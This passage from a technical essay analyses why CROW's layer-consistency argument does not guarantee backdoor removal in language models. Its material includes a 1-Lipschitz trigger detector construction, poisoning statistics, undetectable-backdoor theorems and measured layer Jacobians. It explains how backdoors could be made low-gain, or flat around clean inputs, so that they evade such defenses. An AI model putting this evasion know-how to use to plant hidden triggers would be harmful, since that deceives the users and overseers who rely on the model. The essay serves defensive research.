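3. If consecutive hidden states are almost equal, $\|H^{(l)} - H^{(l-1)}\| \approx 0$, each layer is near-isometric and has a gain near 1.
4. The product then stays near 1, so the trigger cannot move the deep hidden states far.

Two further claims connect these steps to CROW's loss. Min and colleagues argue that small angles between hidden states imply small differences between them, because LayerNorm keeps their lengths within a narrow range. They cite Parseval networks for the link between small differences and limited gain.

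The chain rule behind the product of Jacobians is correct for very small changes. The rest of the argument does not hold in general, although weaker versions of some parts do.

### A text trigger is not a small change

If every token's embedding has length 1 and the embeddings of different tokens are orthogonal, swapping one token for another moves the input by $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, more than the length of either embedding. If the two embeddings are only 60 degrees apart, the swap still moves the input by 1.

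Real embeddings also leave gaps between tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbor, measured as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median is 0.106 and the minimum is 0.030. The smallest perturbation size for which the paper certifies its findings is 0.001, so even the closest pair of tokens is 30 times farther apart than that. The paper therefore applies its guarantees to continuous perturbations of the embeddings and not to word substitutions. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) makes the same distinction, between attacks that append a fixed number of tokens of the attacker's choice and attacks that move each embedding within a small ball. A text backdoor belongs to the first kind, but the argument for CROW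 treats it as the second.

The triggers in the CROW experiments are inserted phrases, which make the input longer, so the difference $\delta$ is undefined until one chooses how to align the two texts. If one compares them position by position, every token after the insertion is shifted. With 50 shifted tokens and orthogonal embeddings, $\delta$ has a length of 10.

CROW's own training perturbations aren't small either. The method shifts each coordinate of the embeddings by 0.1 in the direction that most increases the consistency loss. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, that adds a vector of length 6.4 to each token. By comparison, the start-of-text token in Mistral-7B, a model of this width, has an embedding of length 0.14, according to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026). Large perturbations may well help in practice, since a defense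 against inserted phrases has to cope with large changes. But a linear approximation isn't reliable for perturbations this large.

For a change of any size, the exact formula is

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J(x + t\delta)\,\delta\; dt ,$$

which averages the Jacobian along the straight line from the clean input to the triggered one. The Jacobian at the clean input describes only the start of that line. The argument can still survive large triggers if each layer's gain has a bound that holds everywhere, and the small difference between consecutive hidden states would have to supply that bound.

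### Small steps between layers do not limit the gain

It doesn't supply it. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ from the first section already showed that a layer can stay close to the identity and still have a slope of 11. One might hope that an even smaller step would force the slope toward 1, but it can do the opposite. Consider

$$F(x) = x + \varepsilon \sin(x/\varepsilon^2).$$

This layer never moves its input by more than $\varepsilon$. Its slope is $1 + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos(x/\varepsilon^2)$, which has a maximum of $1 + 1/\varepsilon$. The maximum is 101 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,001 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so keeping a layer close to the identity does not limit its gain, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

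Two ReLU units are enough to build such an example. They can add a ramp that is flat at 0, rises by 0.01 over an interval of length 0.0001, and is flat afterwards. The layer's gain is 101 inside that interval and exactly 1 everywhere else. If no training example falls in the interval, the layer will appear perfectly isometric when measured on the training data.

There is a weaker conclusion that does follow. If a layer moves every input by at most $\varepsilon$, it can push two inputs apart by at most $2\varepsilon$, however steep it is in places. The steep ramp above has a gain of 101, but only for differences too small to matter much. Over $N$ layers,

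$$\|H^{(N)} - \tilde H^{(N)}\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + 2N\varepsilon ,$$

where $H$ and $\tilde H$ are the clean and triggered hidden states. With 32 layers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the trigger can add at most 0.64 to the distance between them. This is a legitimate version of what Min and colleagues want to prove, and it needs no Jacobians at all.

The argument depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. The steps must be small on triggered inputs as well as clean ones, but the defender doesn't know the trigger. The steps must also be small in absolute terms, which limits everything the network does. In this example, no context, useful or harmful, could move a token's hidden state more than 0.32 from its embedding.

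Trained models take much larger steps. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports that the start token's hidden state in Mistral-7B grows from length 0.14 at the embedding to 6.02 after the first layer and 265 a few layers later. These lengths are averages over eight prompts, with a standard deviation of zero, because the start token cannot attend to later tokens and so has the same hidden state in every prompt. The vector becomes about 1,900 times as long while the difference between prompts stays exactly zero. In real models, as in constructed examples, how far a hidden state moves is a separate quantity from how much the network amplifies differences.

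### Angles and lengths

The consistency loss measures angles, which weakens the link to gain further. For one token and one pair of layers it is

$$1 - \cos\!\big(h^{(l)}, h^{(l-1)}\big),$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the token's hidden state after layer $l$. A layer that triples every vector has a loss of zero and a gain of 3, and 32 such layers have a gain of about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$. A layer that turns every vector by 90 degrees has a gain of exactly 1 and a loss of 1, halfway to the maximum. So a layer can have zero loss without being isometric, or be perfectly isometric and have a large loss.

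Still, measuring angles makes sense in a transformer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that in the common pre-norm design, each block works on a normalized hidden state, so it depends far more on the state's direction than on its length. If one layer tripled every vector, the next block would work on almost the same normalized input. Tripling is therefore not a plausible backdoor, though the example does refute the claim that the consistency loss enforces near-isometry.

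A more important question is whether the angle between a clean and a triggered hidden state can grow. If the loss were exactly zero on every input, this angle could not change because no hidden state would turn, but no information would pass between tokens either. If some turning is allowed, an angular version of the sine example shows that the angle can grow. In a plane, if a layer turns the vector at angle $\varphi$ by $0.01\sin(10{,}000\,\varphi)$ radians, its loss never exceeds 0.00005, but it can stretch small differences in angle by a factor of 101.

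The size of the loss is also misleading, because the loss grows with the square of the angle. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a turn of 8.1 degrees, which moves the vector by about 14 percent of its length. If a clean and a triggered hidden state start out pointing in the same direction and turn opposite ways by this much in each layer, they can point in opposite directions after 12 layers.

As Min and colleagues write the loss, it also doesn't penalize the step from the embeddings to the first layer, because its sum begins with the step from the first layer to the second. Yet they measured the largest gap between triggered and clean inputs at the step the loss leaves out.

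This leaves the claim that LayerNorm keeps lengths within a tight band. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and measured hidden states before and after normalization. (RMSNorm is a variant of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. The Llama models use it.)

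| Model | Where measured | Mean length | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Before normalization | 44.3 | 19.6 | 3,288 |
| Llama-2-7B | After normalization, as input to attention | 26.2 | 0.6 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before normalization | 12.1 | 3.2 | 549 |
| Llama-3-8B | After normalization, as input to attention | 29.5 | 0.6 | 46 |

The tight band exists only after normalization. Gupta and colleagues explain that the layer normalizes a copy of the hidden state, passes the copy to attention or to the feed-forward network, and adds the output to the original, unnormalized hidden state. CROW's loss compares these unnormalized sums, which can point in the same direction but differ in length by a factor of 70.

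Well-trained models also don't seem to tend toward a tight band. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) report in *LayerRoPE* that hidden states often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the last layers, and they argue that this growth is useful. Their normalization scheme makes the hidden states grow even more but regulates how strongly each block reads from and writes to them. In their experiments with networks of up to 512 layers, it had the lowest loss at every depth.

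### A valid bound preserves the trigger

The bound for residual layers from the first section can supply the missing step. If the added part $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $L < 1$, the gain stays between $1 - L$ and $1 + L$. This condition limits how quickly $g$ varies, whereas the consistency loss restricts how far $g$ turns the hidden state. Behrmann and colleagues enforce the Lipschitz condition by limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

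Min and colleagues cite Parseval networks at this point, but Cisse and colleagues' result for those networks also relies on the weights. It doesn't use the difference between consecutive hidden states, so it doesn't support the claim that making this difference small limits the gain.

Suppose, though, that a defender did enforce the valid condition. The lower bound $1 - L$ then becomes a problem, because the network must preserve the difference between a triggered and a clean input. Behrmann and colleagues show how completely it does so. Given a layer's output $y$, one can recover the input by starting with $x_0 = y$ and repeating

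$$x_{i+1} = y - g(x_i).$$

With $L = 0.1$, each repetition reduces the error at least tenfold. Applying this layer by layer recovers the embeddings, including those of the trigger, from the last hidden states.

Near-isometric layers cannot erase a trigger's signal, because erasing it would require some layer to shrink it. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) explains that designers of networks meant to recognize unfamiliar inputs enforce near-isometry to preserve the signals that distinguish those inputs, and a triggered input is also unfamiliar. The final output layer can still discard the signal, but whether it does depends on what the network has learned.

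There is one case in which isometry really would remove a trigger that appears earlier in the text, and it is instructive. Language models of the usual kind let each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. For two tokens with one-number hidden states, the layer's Jacobian is therefore

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ c & b \end{pmatrix},$$

where $c$ is the influence of the first token on the second. If both singular values are exactly 1, every row and column has length 1. The first row gives $a^2 = 1$, the first column gives $a^2 + c^2 = 1$, and so $c = 0$. The same reasoning applies to any number of tokens with hidden states of equal width. An exactly isometric language model is immune to triggers in earlier tokens because it can't use earlier tokens for anything. If the singular values may range from 0.9 to 1.1, $c$ can be as large as 0.2 in each layer, and the influence can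 add up over many layers. The model can use context again, and so can a backdoor.

### A trigger detector that does not amplify

The last step of the argument assumes that a backdoor needs amplification inside the network. A small construction shows that it doesn't.

Let the trigger consist of $k$ tokens, all of which must be present. Let $s_i$ be 1 if token $i$ appears in the input and 0 if it does not. A single ReLU unit can detect the whole combination:

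$$D = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{s_1 + \cdots + s_k - (k-1)}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

If any token is missing, the sum is at most $k - 1$ and the output is 0. If all are present, the output is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.33 for nine tokens.

The detector is 1-Lipschitz because its $k$ weights all equal $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the weight vector has length 1, and ReLU never has a slope above 1. With orthogonal embeddings of length 1, each signal $s_i$ is the largest dot product between token $i$'s embedding and any embedding in the input, and computing all $k$ signals never increases a distance either. When the ninth token appears, one signal changes by 1 and the output changes by only 0.33, so the detector shrinks the difference while still responding only to the full trigger.

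This unit is not near-isometric on its own, because it discards most of the information in its input, but a residual layer containing it can be. The layer keeps its input and adds one tenth of $D$ to an unused coordinate of the hidden state. The added part has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.1, so the layer's gain lies between 0.9 and 1.1 everywhere. Ten such layers, all writing to the same coordinate, produce a total of 0.33 for a nine-token trigger.

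Longer triggers give weaker signals in this design because it uses a single ReLU unit. The function $\min(s_1, \dots, s_k)$ is also 1-Lipschitz, since a minimum can't change by more than the input that changes most. Its output is 1 when all the tokens are present, for any $k$, and 0 otherwise. A Lipschitz bound of 1 therefore doesn't by itself prevent long and very specific triggers.

### The output scale

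For the backdoor to work, a signal of 0.33 has to change the model's answer. The last hidden state passes through an output matrix that gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the output matrix multiplies the detector's coordinate by 30, the full nine-token trigger adds 10 to the logit of the attacker's token. This multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000, which would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 69 percent.

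For the single-unit detector, the scale needed for 10 logits is $10\sqrt{k}$:

| Conditions that must all hold ($k$) | Detector output | Output scale needed for 10 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 17 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 30 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 100 |

The constraints discussed here do not limit this scale. CROW's loss compares hidden states, so it does not constrain the output matrix, which comes after the last hidden state. Cisse and colleagues constrain the hidden layers but apply only ordinary weight decay to the last layer, which they expect to control the overall Lipschitz constant.

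A defender could also constrain the output matrix, but a language model needs a large output scale to make justifiably confident predictions, and the same scale allows a weak trigger signal to decide the output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, giving one token a probability of 99 percent requires a lead of about 15 logits if all the others are tied. If the last hidden state and every row of the output matrix had length 1, no token could lead another by more than 2 logits, so the model could never be confident, even about how to finish a common phrase. Image classifiers have a milder version of this problem: the network of Chiron and colleagues with the most accurate confidence had a bound well above 1.

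Lowering the output scale would weaken the trigger, but it would weaken useful behaviors in the same proportion. One of the attacks in the CROW experiments activates only if three separate phrases are all present. Correctly answering a question about the capital of Australia in 1920 also depends on three conditions: the question concerns a capital, the country is Australia, and the date falls between 1901 and 1927, when Melbourne was the seat of government. If a model handles both with a three-input detector, both signals are 0.58, because the formula does not depend on where the conditions came from. An output scale of 17 gives each of them 10 logits, and a scale of 5 gives each about 3.

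*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) similarly showed that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. The paper gives a detection method with guarantees under the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. This method finds poisoned examples rather than limiting gain, but a defense that limits gain also needs an assumption of this kind to be selective, for example that backdoors amplify more sharply than the useful behaviors around them.

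### What training might still do

That assumption could be true. The detector shows that a low-gain backdoor is possible, but training may not produce one. When an attacker poisons a model in the usual way, nothing in the training rewards low gain, so the backdoor may be much sharper than it needs to be. Min and colleagues report suggestive evidence that in backdoored models, triggered inputs produce less consistent hidden states from layer to layer than clean inputs do. A penalty on this inconsistency could then disturb the weights that the backdoor relies on, and fine-tuning on clean data would not rebuild it. Common abilities would recover because the same data trains them.

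This is the best reply to the counterexamples, and it is reasonable, but it replaces the original argument with a different one. In the new argument, the constraint would work by changing which solution training finds, even though gentler backdoors remain possible. Only experiments can establish that, since no bound on Jacobians can.

The two explanations make different predictions. If a limit on gain removes backdoors, it should do so however the attacker trained them, and it should also weaken useful behaviors that need equally strong amplification. If the effect comes from training, an attacker who applies the consistency loss while planting the backdoor should be able to produce one that survives. Useful behaviors would then be at risk mainly when the clean data does not exercise them, and a few hundred ordinary instructions would not exercise most of the rare facts a model has learned.

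## Why measurements on ordinary inputs can miss rare ones

A limit on gain can stop a trigger only if the limit holds at triggered inputs, and the defender does not know which inputs those are. The claim that a network's gain is near 1 can mean any of the following:

- **On average over random weights.** Theories of initialization, including those of dynamical isometry, prove claims of this kind.
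- **On the training data.** Researchers check this by computing Jacobians of the trained network at a sample of inputs.
- **On every input.** This takes a proof, for example one based on the spectral norms of the weights.

Only a gain near 1 on every input constrains a trigger that nobody has seen.

### How far apart the claims are

Training alone is enough to separate the first claim from the other two. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) tracked the largest Jacobian norm over the training set while small ReLU networks learned. The norm grew 63-fold in a network with 256 units per layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536, a width at which theory often assumes that training barely changes the network.

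The gap between a network's largest Jacobian norm on the training data and its largest over all inputs, the Lipschitz constant, is harder to measure. For ResNet50, a standard image model, Khromov and Singh computed the largest Jacobian norm on 200,000 ImageNet pictures and compared it with the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds. The two differ by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the true Lipschitz constant lies between them. Computing it exactly is NP-hard. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), exact methods exist for ReLU networks on bounded sets of inputs, while the scalable methods that extrapolate from samples are often accurate but don't give a guaranteed bound.

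Khromov and Singh argue that the true constant is much closer to the sampled value than to the layer-by-layer bound. They blended the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms with one another, and the norms of the blends were less than twice as high. In a toy problem with two input numbers, the largest norm was 136 on the training points and 144 on a million points spread over the whole square, while the layer-by-layer bound was 389.

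This is good evidence about ordinary networks near ordinary data. But nobody had planted a backdoor in these networks, and a blend of two ordinary photographs does not contain a trigger. Dense sampling also works only in very few dimensions. Even a 3×3 grayscale patch has $256^9$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, possible patterns.

Jacobian norms measured on training data are also likely to be low. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify every handwritten digit in their training set correctly, then measured Jacobian norms along closed paths through the space of images. The norms were lower near the training images than elsewhere. Their norm describes the average response to small random changes, which can hide a single direction in which the network responds strongly. If a network amplifies changes in one direction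 100 times and does not respond to changes in any other, it amplifies a random change to a 784-pixel image only about 3.6 times.

### What a Jacobian penalty adds up to

Suppose a backdoor works like a switch, and call the inputs at which the switch is partway between off and on its transition region. Let the squared norm of the Jacobian be 1 on ordinary inputs and 10,000 in the transition region, which corresponds to a gain of 100. A Jacobian penalty averages this quantity over the data. If a share $p$ of the inputs falls in the transition region, the average is

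$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot 10{,}000 .$$

| Share of inputs in the transition region | Average squared norm |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One in a billion | 1.00001 |
| One in a million | 1.01 |
| One in 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 percent | 101 |

Real attacks span most of this range. Min and colleagues placed 500 poisoned instructions among 52,000, which is close to 1 percent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 1.6 of every million training tokens. Each document contained the trigger once, so the trigger appeared about once per billion tokens.

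A sample will usually miss a region this small. If the region has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 random inputs miss it about 90 percent of the time, and the measured average is then exactly 1. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem for any behavior much rarer than one in $n$. A sample of $n$ inputs almost always contains no example of the behavior, so it cannot be used to tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

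Better sampling can help if one knows which failure to look for. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling toward partial texts that seem more likely to end in a specified failure. Such estimates matter because, at the scale of deployed models, even very unlikely failures will eventually happen (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). With a backdoor, however, the probability of the trigger in ordinary use is a poor measure of risk, because an attacker types it on purpose.

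A penalty can affect training even when its average is small. Suppose the poisoned examples lie in the transition region and make up a share $p$ of the data. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, keeping the backdoor adds about $10{,}000\,\lambda p$ to the training objective. Dropping it raises the loss on the poisoned examples by, say, 10, which adds $10p$. Because $p$ cancels, dropping the backdoor lowers the objective whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.001, however rare the poison is. The same arithmetic applies to a rare fact that needs an equally steep switch.

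On clean data, $p$ is zero and both terms vanish, so training does not directly push the backdoor to change. The same penalty may therefore affect a steep switch when applied during training on poisoned data, but not when applied later on clean data.

### A switch is flat at both ends

Even with poisoned data, the penalty acts only if the poisoned examples lie where the switch is steep. They may not. Let $s$ be 0 without the trigger and 1 with it, and let the switch output

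$$g(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le 0.495 \\ 100\,(s - 0.495) & 0.495 < s < 0.505 \\ 1 & s \ge 0.505 . \end{cases}$$

The gain is 100 in the middle and exactly zero at both $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. A Jacobian computed at a clean input or a fully triggered one does not reveal the switch, although the two outputs differ by 1. If a text trigger is either present or absent, no actual text falls between the two inputs, but a photograph with a half-transparent sticker could fall between a clean image and a fully triggered one.

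Trained image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) added random noise to images 250 times and recorded how much the predicted class varied. In networks whose backdoors worked about 99 percent of the time, predictions varied less around triggered images than around clean ones, and they became steadier as the backdoors became more reliable. This contradicted a common intuition that poisoned images lie close to their original class, in a region where small changes often alter the prediction.

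Grosse and colleagues measured whether the predicted class changed, which is a coarser measure than a derivative. They also found that other artificial patterns, including some adversarial perturbations, lead to similarly steady predictions, so low sensitivity doesn't prove there is a backdoor. But a defender who searches for backdoors by looking for high sensitivity at triggered inputs could easily miss them, because sensitivity there can be low.

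### Searching around the clean inputs

CROW tries to compensate for the lack of triggered examples by altering clean ones. It shifts the embeddings of each clean text in the direction that increases the consistency loss, then penalizes the loss there. Training therefore covers embeddings that no clean text produces, where the hidden states seem likely to be less consistent.

This search is weak because its step isn't aimed at the trigger. CROW calculates the step from the slope at the clean text, where the switch above has no slope and so doesn't affect the step's direction. The step is long, 6.4 per token in the earlier example, but a step of that length in a direction unrelated to the trigger typically moves the embedding only about 0.1 along the trigger's direction, compared with about 5 for a step aimed at the trigger. If embeddings have length 1, the unrelated step raises $s$ from 0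 to about 0.1, well short of 0.495.

Real switches may not be perfectly flat, since language models mostly use smooth functions, and a slight slope could be enough to guide the search. Min and colleagues tested how much the perturbation contributed on Llama-2-7B, using backdoors that make the model refuse a request. For a one-word trigger, the attack success rate was 94.5 percent without a defense, 49.0 percent with the consistency loss on unperturbed embeddings, and 19.6 percent with the perturbation added. For a trigger made of three phrases, the rates were 82.2, 18.8 and 2.4 percent.

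The perturbation clearly helps, but perhaps because it strengthens the penalty rather than because it finds the trigger. It is designed to increase the loss that training then reduces. The penalty's strength matters a great deal, since raising its weight by 1 reduced the remaining 19.6 percent to below 3 percent. Min and colleagues also have not tested attackers who adapt to the defense, for instance by training the switch to be flat around clean text.

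### A backdoor that no test can reliably detect

One might hope to solve all these problems with a better test. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for one class of networks and one kind of backdoor, no such test exists. Their setting is a customer who pays someone else to train a model and then receives all its weights. They make three assumptions about the model:

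- Its first layer is a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers that turns $n$ input numbers into a much smaller number $m$. Training leaves this layer unchanged.
- The remaining layers, taken together, are bi-Lipschitz.
- Inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

A dishonest trainer changes only how they draw the random matrix, and keeps a secret pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s, one for each input number. Adding this pattern to any input barely changes the model's output.

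The theorem limits how well any test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a test's probability of flagging a model differs between the two by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$. With $n$ = 1,000,000 inputs and $m$ = 10,000, that is about 0.1. The limit holds for tests with unlimited computing power and full access to the weights, so it covers tests based on singular values, average Jacobians or the exact Lipschitz constant. The limit can't be lowered much, because a test that sums the squares of the matrix's entries achieves a difference of about this size.

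Such a result is possible because honest models contain patterns of this kind too. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing one. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this advantage as backdoor strength: the smallest difference in output that an outsider can efficiently achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference between an input and its altered version. They prove that it is at least roughly

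$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the distortion of the later layers, their upper Lipschitz constant divided by their lower one. In the example above, with a distortion of 600, this is about $10^{22}$.

The proof that outsiders cannot find such pairs assumes that learning with errors is hard. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on this problem. The assumption has held up well under recent scrutiny. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on lattice problems, the family that includes learning with errors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of some lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which are the kind used here, and some of its other results strengthen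 the case for relying on them.

### Why bi-Lipschitz later layers do not help

The proof needs the bi-Lipschitz condition, even though the condition looks like a defense. The upper bound keeps two inputs that nearly coincide after the first layer close together at the output. The lower bound ensures that any two inputs with nearly equal outputs were already close after the first layer, and finding such a pair is cryptographically hard. Without the lower bound, an outsider might find pairs that a later layer merges, and the secret pattern would give no provable advantage. Since $\beta$ is in the denominator, the guaranteed strength is greatest when the later layers are closest to isometric.

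The secret pattern in this backdoor makes distant inputs produce nearby outputs, which is the reverse of what a trigger does. Someone could use it to alter a picture throughout and still have a matching system treat it as the original, but it does not make a model insert malicious code when a phrase appears. The theorem therefore does not refute the claim that near-isometric layers suppress triggers.

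The backdoor is possible because the first layer compresses its input. A matrix that maps $n$ numbers to fewer than $n$ must send some nonzero differences between inputs to zero, so it cannot satisfy the lower half of a two-sided bound. If the whole network met a tight two-sided bound, distant inputs could not produce the same output.

Yet on ordinary data, this layer looks nearly isometric. A suitably scaled random matrix with 256 outputs typically changes the distance between two given images by about 4 percent. As Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, the guarantee that distances are nearly preserved covers any moderately large set of points chosen before the matrix is drawn, but not points chosen afterwards. If the matrix has ten times as many inputs as outputs, then, ignoring constants, it should shrink some differences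 between points by a factor of about $3^{10}$, or 59,000, even when the entries of those differences are limited to $-1$, 0 and 1. The paper gives evidence that efficient searches can find only differences that shrink by a factor of about 3.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also built a small model for 784-pixel pictures of clothing, with a first layer of 256 outputs. A linear classifier applied to the model's output was about 89 percent accurate, and adding a scaled-up secret pattern to a picture of a boot changed the output less than replacing the picture with one of another boot. The theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size, since $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 and the formula for strength gives a value below 1. In a separate test on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted pattern produced an output of length $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, while the shortest output found by any of three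 search algorithms had length 0.03. The proof of statistical undetectability no longer applies to patterns this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they leave the question open.

Bogdanov and colleagues review several other constructions that do hide sharp switches, in which a small change to the input has a large effect. If users can only query a model, very weak cryptographic assumptions are enough to make such a backdoor undetectable to any efficient test. When users also have the weights, some proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, and others cover larger networks and language models that contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which are far too inefficient for practical use. They also mention a 2026 result for pre-trained image classifiers, which hides a backdoor from efficient tests but not from tests with unlimited computing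 power. None of these results shows that ordinary poisoning creates such a hidden switch, and the models it produces may be much easier to examine.

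## Jacobians and trigger circuits measured in trained language models

Although backdoors can work with less amplification, ordinary training could produce ones that rely on strong amplification. A limit on gain would remove these selectively only if, in real language models, triggers travel along strongly amplified directions and useful computation mostly does not. Researchers have measured parts of both conditions.

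### How far trained layers are from isometry

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, for the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. From each Jacobian they calculated the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. A layer whose gains all lie between 0.9 and 1.1 has a condition number of at most 1.2. The layers of Llama are nowhere near that:

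| Layers of Llama 3.1 8B | Condition number | Overlap of input and output directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | about 1,000,000 | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 20–31 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.56 |

The last column gives the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 if the two sets coincide, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. OLMo and Gemma show similar patterns.

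A large condition number can come from stretching some directions or from shrinking others. In all three models, the largest singular value changes comparatively little across the middle and late layers, while the smallest falls sharply at both ends of the network. The late layers therefore have large condition numbers mainly because they nearly erase some directions. Preventing this would take a two-sided constraint, since an upper bound such as spectral capping still allows very small singular values.

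The late layers are also the closest to the identity map. Each layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a term from the layer's own computation. In Llama, the size of that term relative to the whole Jacobian falls from 0.96 in the early layers to 0.52 in the late ones. The late layers still have condition numbers above 100,000, so they are not near-isometric.

For OLMo, Fernando and Guitchounts could compare the trained model with its random initialization. Before training, the eigenvalues of every layer after the first are tightly clustered around 1. Training spreads them out, so a modern language model moves away from its initialization much as Khromov and Singh's small ReLU networks did.

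### Why eigenvalues can miss amplification

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. A complex pair of eigenvalues means that the matrix rotates a plane while stretching or shrinking it. For a symmetric matrix, the sizes of the eigenvalues equal the singular values, and the same is true of rotations and of all other matrices that mathematicians call normal. For a non-normal matrix, the two can be very different. Take

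$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix turns the input $(0, 1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$, even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5. Its singular values are about 10.02 and 0.025. The input direction it stretches most is almost exactly the second axis, and the resulting output points almost exactly along the first. Applying the matrix repeatedly to $(0, 1)$ gives a vector of length about 10 after one step and after two, 7.5 after three, and only 0.2 after ten. Eigenvalues describe this long-run decay. But a network applies each layer only once, so the initial jump matters for a trigger, and singular values measure that jump.

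By these measures, trained layers are strongly non-normal, especially early ones. Fernando and Guitchounts emphasize that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues of each layer's average Jacobian come in complex pairs, and they conclude that models process information largely by rotating it. That figure is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a matrix of the same size (4,096 by 4,096) filled with independent Gaussian random numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which means nearly 99 percent of its eigenvalues are complex.

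### Growth and compression over the whole network

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and calculated each product's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the squared gain. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, each taken as a share of their total. In Llama, it is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. In Gemma, it is 5.9 over 42 layers. In OLMo, the full-depth effective rank was about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards.

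They interpret the Llama result as meaning that only about seven of 4,096 directions survive, but effective rank is a relative measure and doesn't establish that. If a network multiplied seven directions by 1,000 and left the other 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank would be 7.1, yet a trigger's signal could still cross it at full strength in any of those 4,089 directions.

A further experiment connects the compression with amplification. After a suitable rotation of the axes, any square matrix becomes triangular, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal and its non-normal part above it. The two-by-two example already has this form, with eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and a non-normal part of 10. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part above the diagonal from every layer's average Jacobian and multiplied the Jacobians together again. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4 in Llama, from 55.5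 to 314 in OLMo and from 5.9 to 39.3 in Gemma, and the overall size of the products fell by several orders of magnitude. When they replaced the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama, so the compression depends on how training arranged these entries, not just on their size.

Trained models thus seem to have learned to amplify a few directions heavily on ordinary text. This is evidence against the idea that a limit on gain would mostly affect backdoors. But the experiment altered a product of matrices, not a working model, so it does not show how much capability a model would lose without these entries, or which abilities.

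The measurements also leave out attention between tokens. Most text triggers depend on it, because a trigger in earlier words can reach the next prediction only through attention. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's hidden state through a layer without the other tokens. Softmax then gives the token an attention weight of 1 whatever its score, so the Jacobian includes neither the influence of earlier tokens nor the steepness of attention.

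Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, did include attention. They computed how a token's hidden state halfway through a model affects the next token's hidden state near the output, for 768 positions in each of four models, in texts ranging from Swahili encyclopedia articles to contracts and recipes. Their main warning concerns averages. Suppose that a layer's Jacobian is the first matrix below for one text and the second for another:

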